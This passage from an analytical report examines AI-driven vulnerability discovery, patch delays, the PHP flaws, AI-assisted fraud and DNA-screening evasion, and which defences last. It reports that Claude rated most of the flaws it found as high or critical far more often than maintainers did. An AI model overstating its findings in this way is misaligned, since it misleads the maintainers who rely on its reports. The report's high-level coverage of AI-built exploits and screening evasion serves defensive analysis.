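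The backlog is probably less alarming than that, because many of the reports were recent and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Some reports also don't describe a real vulnerability, and nearly two-thirds went to maintainers without an independent check. The maintainers of curl, a common tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

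Claude also tends to overrate how serious the flaws it finds are. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) reports that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. If the partners' flaws followed the same pattern, closer to 6,000 of the 10,000 would deserve a high or critical rating.

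VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, counts only 217 fixes because it uses Anthropic's detailed ledger, which lags behind the summary figures. It compares the 217 with all 37,966 possible flaws and calls the result "a staggering failure". That judgment is too harsh on the maintainers, who hadn't yet heard about most of those flaws. But flaws that haven't been reported are no safer than reported ones that haven't been patched, and Anthropic says that human review limits how many it can report.

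Schneier objects in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic expects people to take its results on trust. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, since attackers could use them, but this means outsiders can't check most of the findings.

Open-source maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies that used a weaker Claude model on their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The difference suggests that open-source projects lack people to write and test fixes, and a model that is better at finding bugs won't solve that problem.

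By early September, just after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, Anthropic's summary listed 421 open-source patches. No one has published a patch total for the partners, so it is hard to say how much of the software people depend on was safer by the time the head start ended. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI* reports that in October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its programme for approved security professionals and offered three levels of access.

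### Two flaws in PHP

A patch protects only the people who install it. In October 2026 this became a problem for PHP, a programming language that runs on about 70% of websites.

*PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that a 2024 security audit found one of two critical flaws in PHP. PHP's developers knew of no way to use that flaw to take over a server, and every fix they considered risked breaking other software, so work on it repeatedly stalled. On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported both flaws after a review with AI tools showed how dangerous they were. The PHP Foundation released the fixes ten weeks later, on 21 October.

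The foundation had given the fixes to some large hosting companies in advance. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, writes that this probably prevented many break-ins. But some information leaked. Calif accidentally published a video of its attack, and the foundation accuses another security firm of releasing the fix early, which let attackers study it before most users could install it. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attacks to 17 October.

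Arghire also reports mass activity soon after the fixes came out, while CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) found no mass exploitation. Both can be right, because many attempts can lead to few break-ins. CrowdSec, which sells protection against such attacks, saw 1,187 internet addresses attempt the attack in five days, but no public attack code worked reliably on an ordinary PHP installation. A pair of flaws that was easier to exploit might have led to far more damage.

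Millions of servers may stay vulnerable. Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, including at least 758,000 with versions too old to receive the fixes. Cisco Talos estimates that about half of vulnerable systems may never get a patch.

### Patching too slowly and too fast

Many essential organisations, such as small utilities, clinics and schools, patch slowly. A clinic may depend on a scanner whose manufacturer has to approve every update, and a school may have no one whose job is to install them. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows. Two months later the WannaCry worm used the flaw to disrupt about a third of England's hospital trusts, which had to cancel thousands of appointments.

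AI makes it more dangerous to install updates slowly because attackers can quickly turn a published fix into an attack. Epoch AI's researchers did this with Firefox in less than two days. If a clinic installs updates once a month, an attacker who works that fast could have four weeks to use each attack before the clinic installs the fix.

Patching in a hurry can also cause outages. On 17 November 2026 an internal network at the US National Security Agency went down. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed patching that followed the PHP alert. Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the Federal Aviation Administration also had outages that month. There is no evidence that these were connected, and Microsoft didn't say whether the faulty network fix that caused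 its outage was related to security.

*Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes experts who think hurried patching was a major factor in the outages, though an official has tied only the NSA's outage to a particular patch. Companies now put emergency patches into core systems within hours, often without full testing. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier.

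Few of those fixes are urgent. Of about 100,000 flaws that researchers and companies disclosed in 2026, attackers are known to have exploited 1,363, or 1.4%. At that rate, attackers would exploit about 16 of Microsoft's 1,200. A hospital that could identify the fixes for those 16 could install them at once and test the rest properly. But nobody knows in advance exactly which ones they are, and agents that can attack with little effort may exploit flaws that human hackers used to ignore.

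Organisations that can't patch quickly can put a filter in front of the vulnerable program. CrowdSec had one for the PHP flaws almost four hours before the official fix. Anthropic also recommends measures that don't depend on any single patch, such as safer default settings and requiring a second proof of identity at login. These measures would have helped against many of the known attackers, who often got in through weak or default passwords.

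### When the target is a person

Software updates can't stop a frightened parent from sending money to a stranger who sounds like their child, but banks can slow the payment down. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 extra hours while they investigate. They also have to refund most victims of bank-transfer scams, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, so both have a reason to look for fraud.

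Delaying a large payment helps only if someone uses the time to check it. Fraudsters often coach victims to tell the bank that everything is fine, and an AI agent can keep coaching them throughout a three-day delay. The bank should ask the customer to talk to a relative or trained staff before it releases the money. Customers making legitimate payments will sometimes find this infuriating, especially if they are trying to buy a house.

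For businesses, the best simple check on a payment request is to call the person back on a number the company already has. In 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated copies of his colleagues. If he had called one of them back, he would probably have uncovered the fraud. The check doesn't require anyone to recognise a fake voice, so it will still work as fakes improve. It fails if the fraudster has taken over the colleague's phone or changed the number in the company's records.

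Defenders can also use AI to detect fraud. A criminal took over the email account of a customer at one of the Glasswing banks and made fake phone calls to arrange a $1.5 million transfer. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped the bank detect and stop it. Anthropic sells the model and chose to report this one success, so the example doesn't show how often such systems catch fraud or how many honest payments they block.

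Harassment rarely involves a bank, so its targets depend more on platforms for protection. A platform can limit how many strangers a new account may contact. If the limit is five a day, an operator with 1,000 fake accounts can still reach 5,000 people a day. A target can avoid all of these accounts by accepting messages only from people they know, but journalists and politicians can't easily do that because their work requires them to hear from strangers.

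Since May 2026, American law has required platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. Platforms must also try to remove identical copies. But an agent can generate a new image instead of reposting the old one, so the victim may have to keep filing new requests.

### Screening DNA orders

One way to defend against biological weapons is to screen purchases of materials. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each request with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. An operator who can get extensive virology knowledge from an unfiltered model would still have to get past these checks or find another source.

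AI can also weaken the comparison. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that screening software missed many of them. They worked with the software's makers on an update, which caught about 97% of the redesigned proteins most likely to work. Screening also has to cover nearly all suppliers, because a malicious buyer needs only one that doesn't check. American rules from 2024 covered only purchases made with federal research money.

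### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

Experts disagree about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University quoted by Grantham-Philips and colleagues, thinks AI is better at exploiting flaws than at fixing them. Anne Neuberger, a former White House security official now at an investment firm, told reporters that AI helps both sides but is more valuable to defenders.

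The number of flaws that AI finds doesn't show how much protection comes from fixing them, since attackers could have found the same flaws. Of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, VulnCheck knows of only two that attackers have exploited, and it concludes that the danger has been exaggerated. That may be right, but the number could also be low because maintainers fixed the flaws before attackers learned of them, which was the purpose of the project. VulnCheck's count also leaves out unpublished flaws and break-ins that nobody has noticed.

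A better test would follow similar organisations over several years and measure how many attacks succeed and how much they cost the victims. Without such a study, the PHP case offers some evidence, which suggests that the amount of protection depends on the defender. Large hosts received the fixes early and had people to install them, so AI's discovery of the flaws probably made these hosts safer. Owners of abandoned websites got no fix, and any attacker could learn from the public alert where to look.

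Bernardi and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest for organisations that already have some capacity to adapt. Others need someone else to make the changes for them. A government could pay for a shared team that maintains the systems of small clinics and water companies, or require manufacturers to supply automatic updates for as long as people are likely to use their products. It could also fund open-source maintainers. Whittaker reports that the PHP Foundation is receiving more bug reports but has about the same number of contributors.

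### How long does a fix last?

Once everyone has installed a fix, the flaw is gone, however good open-weight models become. But a better model can find flaws that an older one missed. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports 22 flaws found in Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6 over two weeks. Mythos Preview found 271 soon afterwards. Epoch AI's attack on Firefox still succeeded in October.

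Software other than Firefox is also vulnerable. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes attacks that an unreleased model developed against Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux. Defenders will have to search for vulnerabilities again with each new generation of models, and each time they will have a few months before open-weight models catch up.

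Fixing most flaws may also give less protection than it seems to. Suppose an attacker's model could find 20 flaws in a program, any one of which is enough to break in. If defenders have a 90% chance of fixing each, the chance that at least one remains is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88%. If the flaws are instead split evenly between two layers of protection, and the attacker has to get through both, the chance that a way in remains is $(1 - 0.9^{10})^2$, or 42%. These figures assume that defenders miss flaws independently, which is optimistic, but they show why an extra layer can give more protection than another round of bug-hunting.

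The most durable defences remove the opportunity to attack. If a company disconnects a server it no longer needs, no future model can break into it. A long random password that nobody leaks will also hold up much better against improving models than a patched program. A hospital that keeps a recent copy of its records offline can restore them even if an agent deletes the originals.
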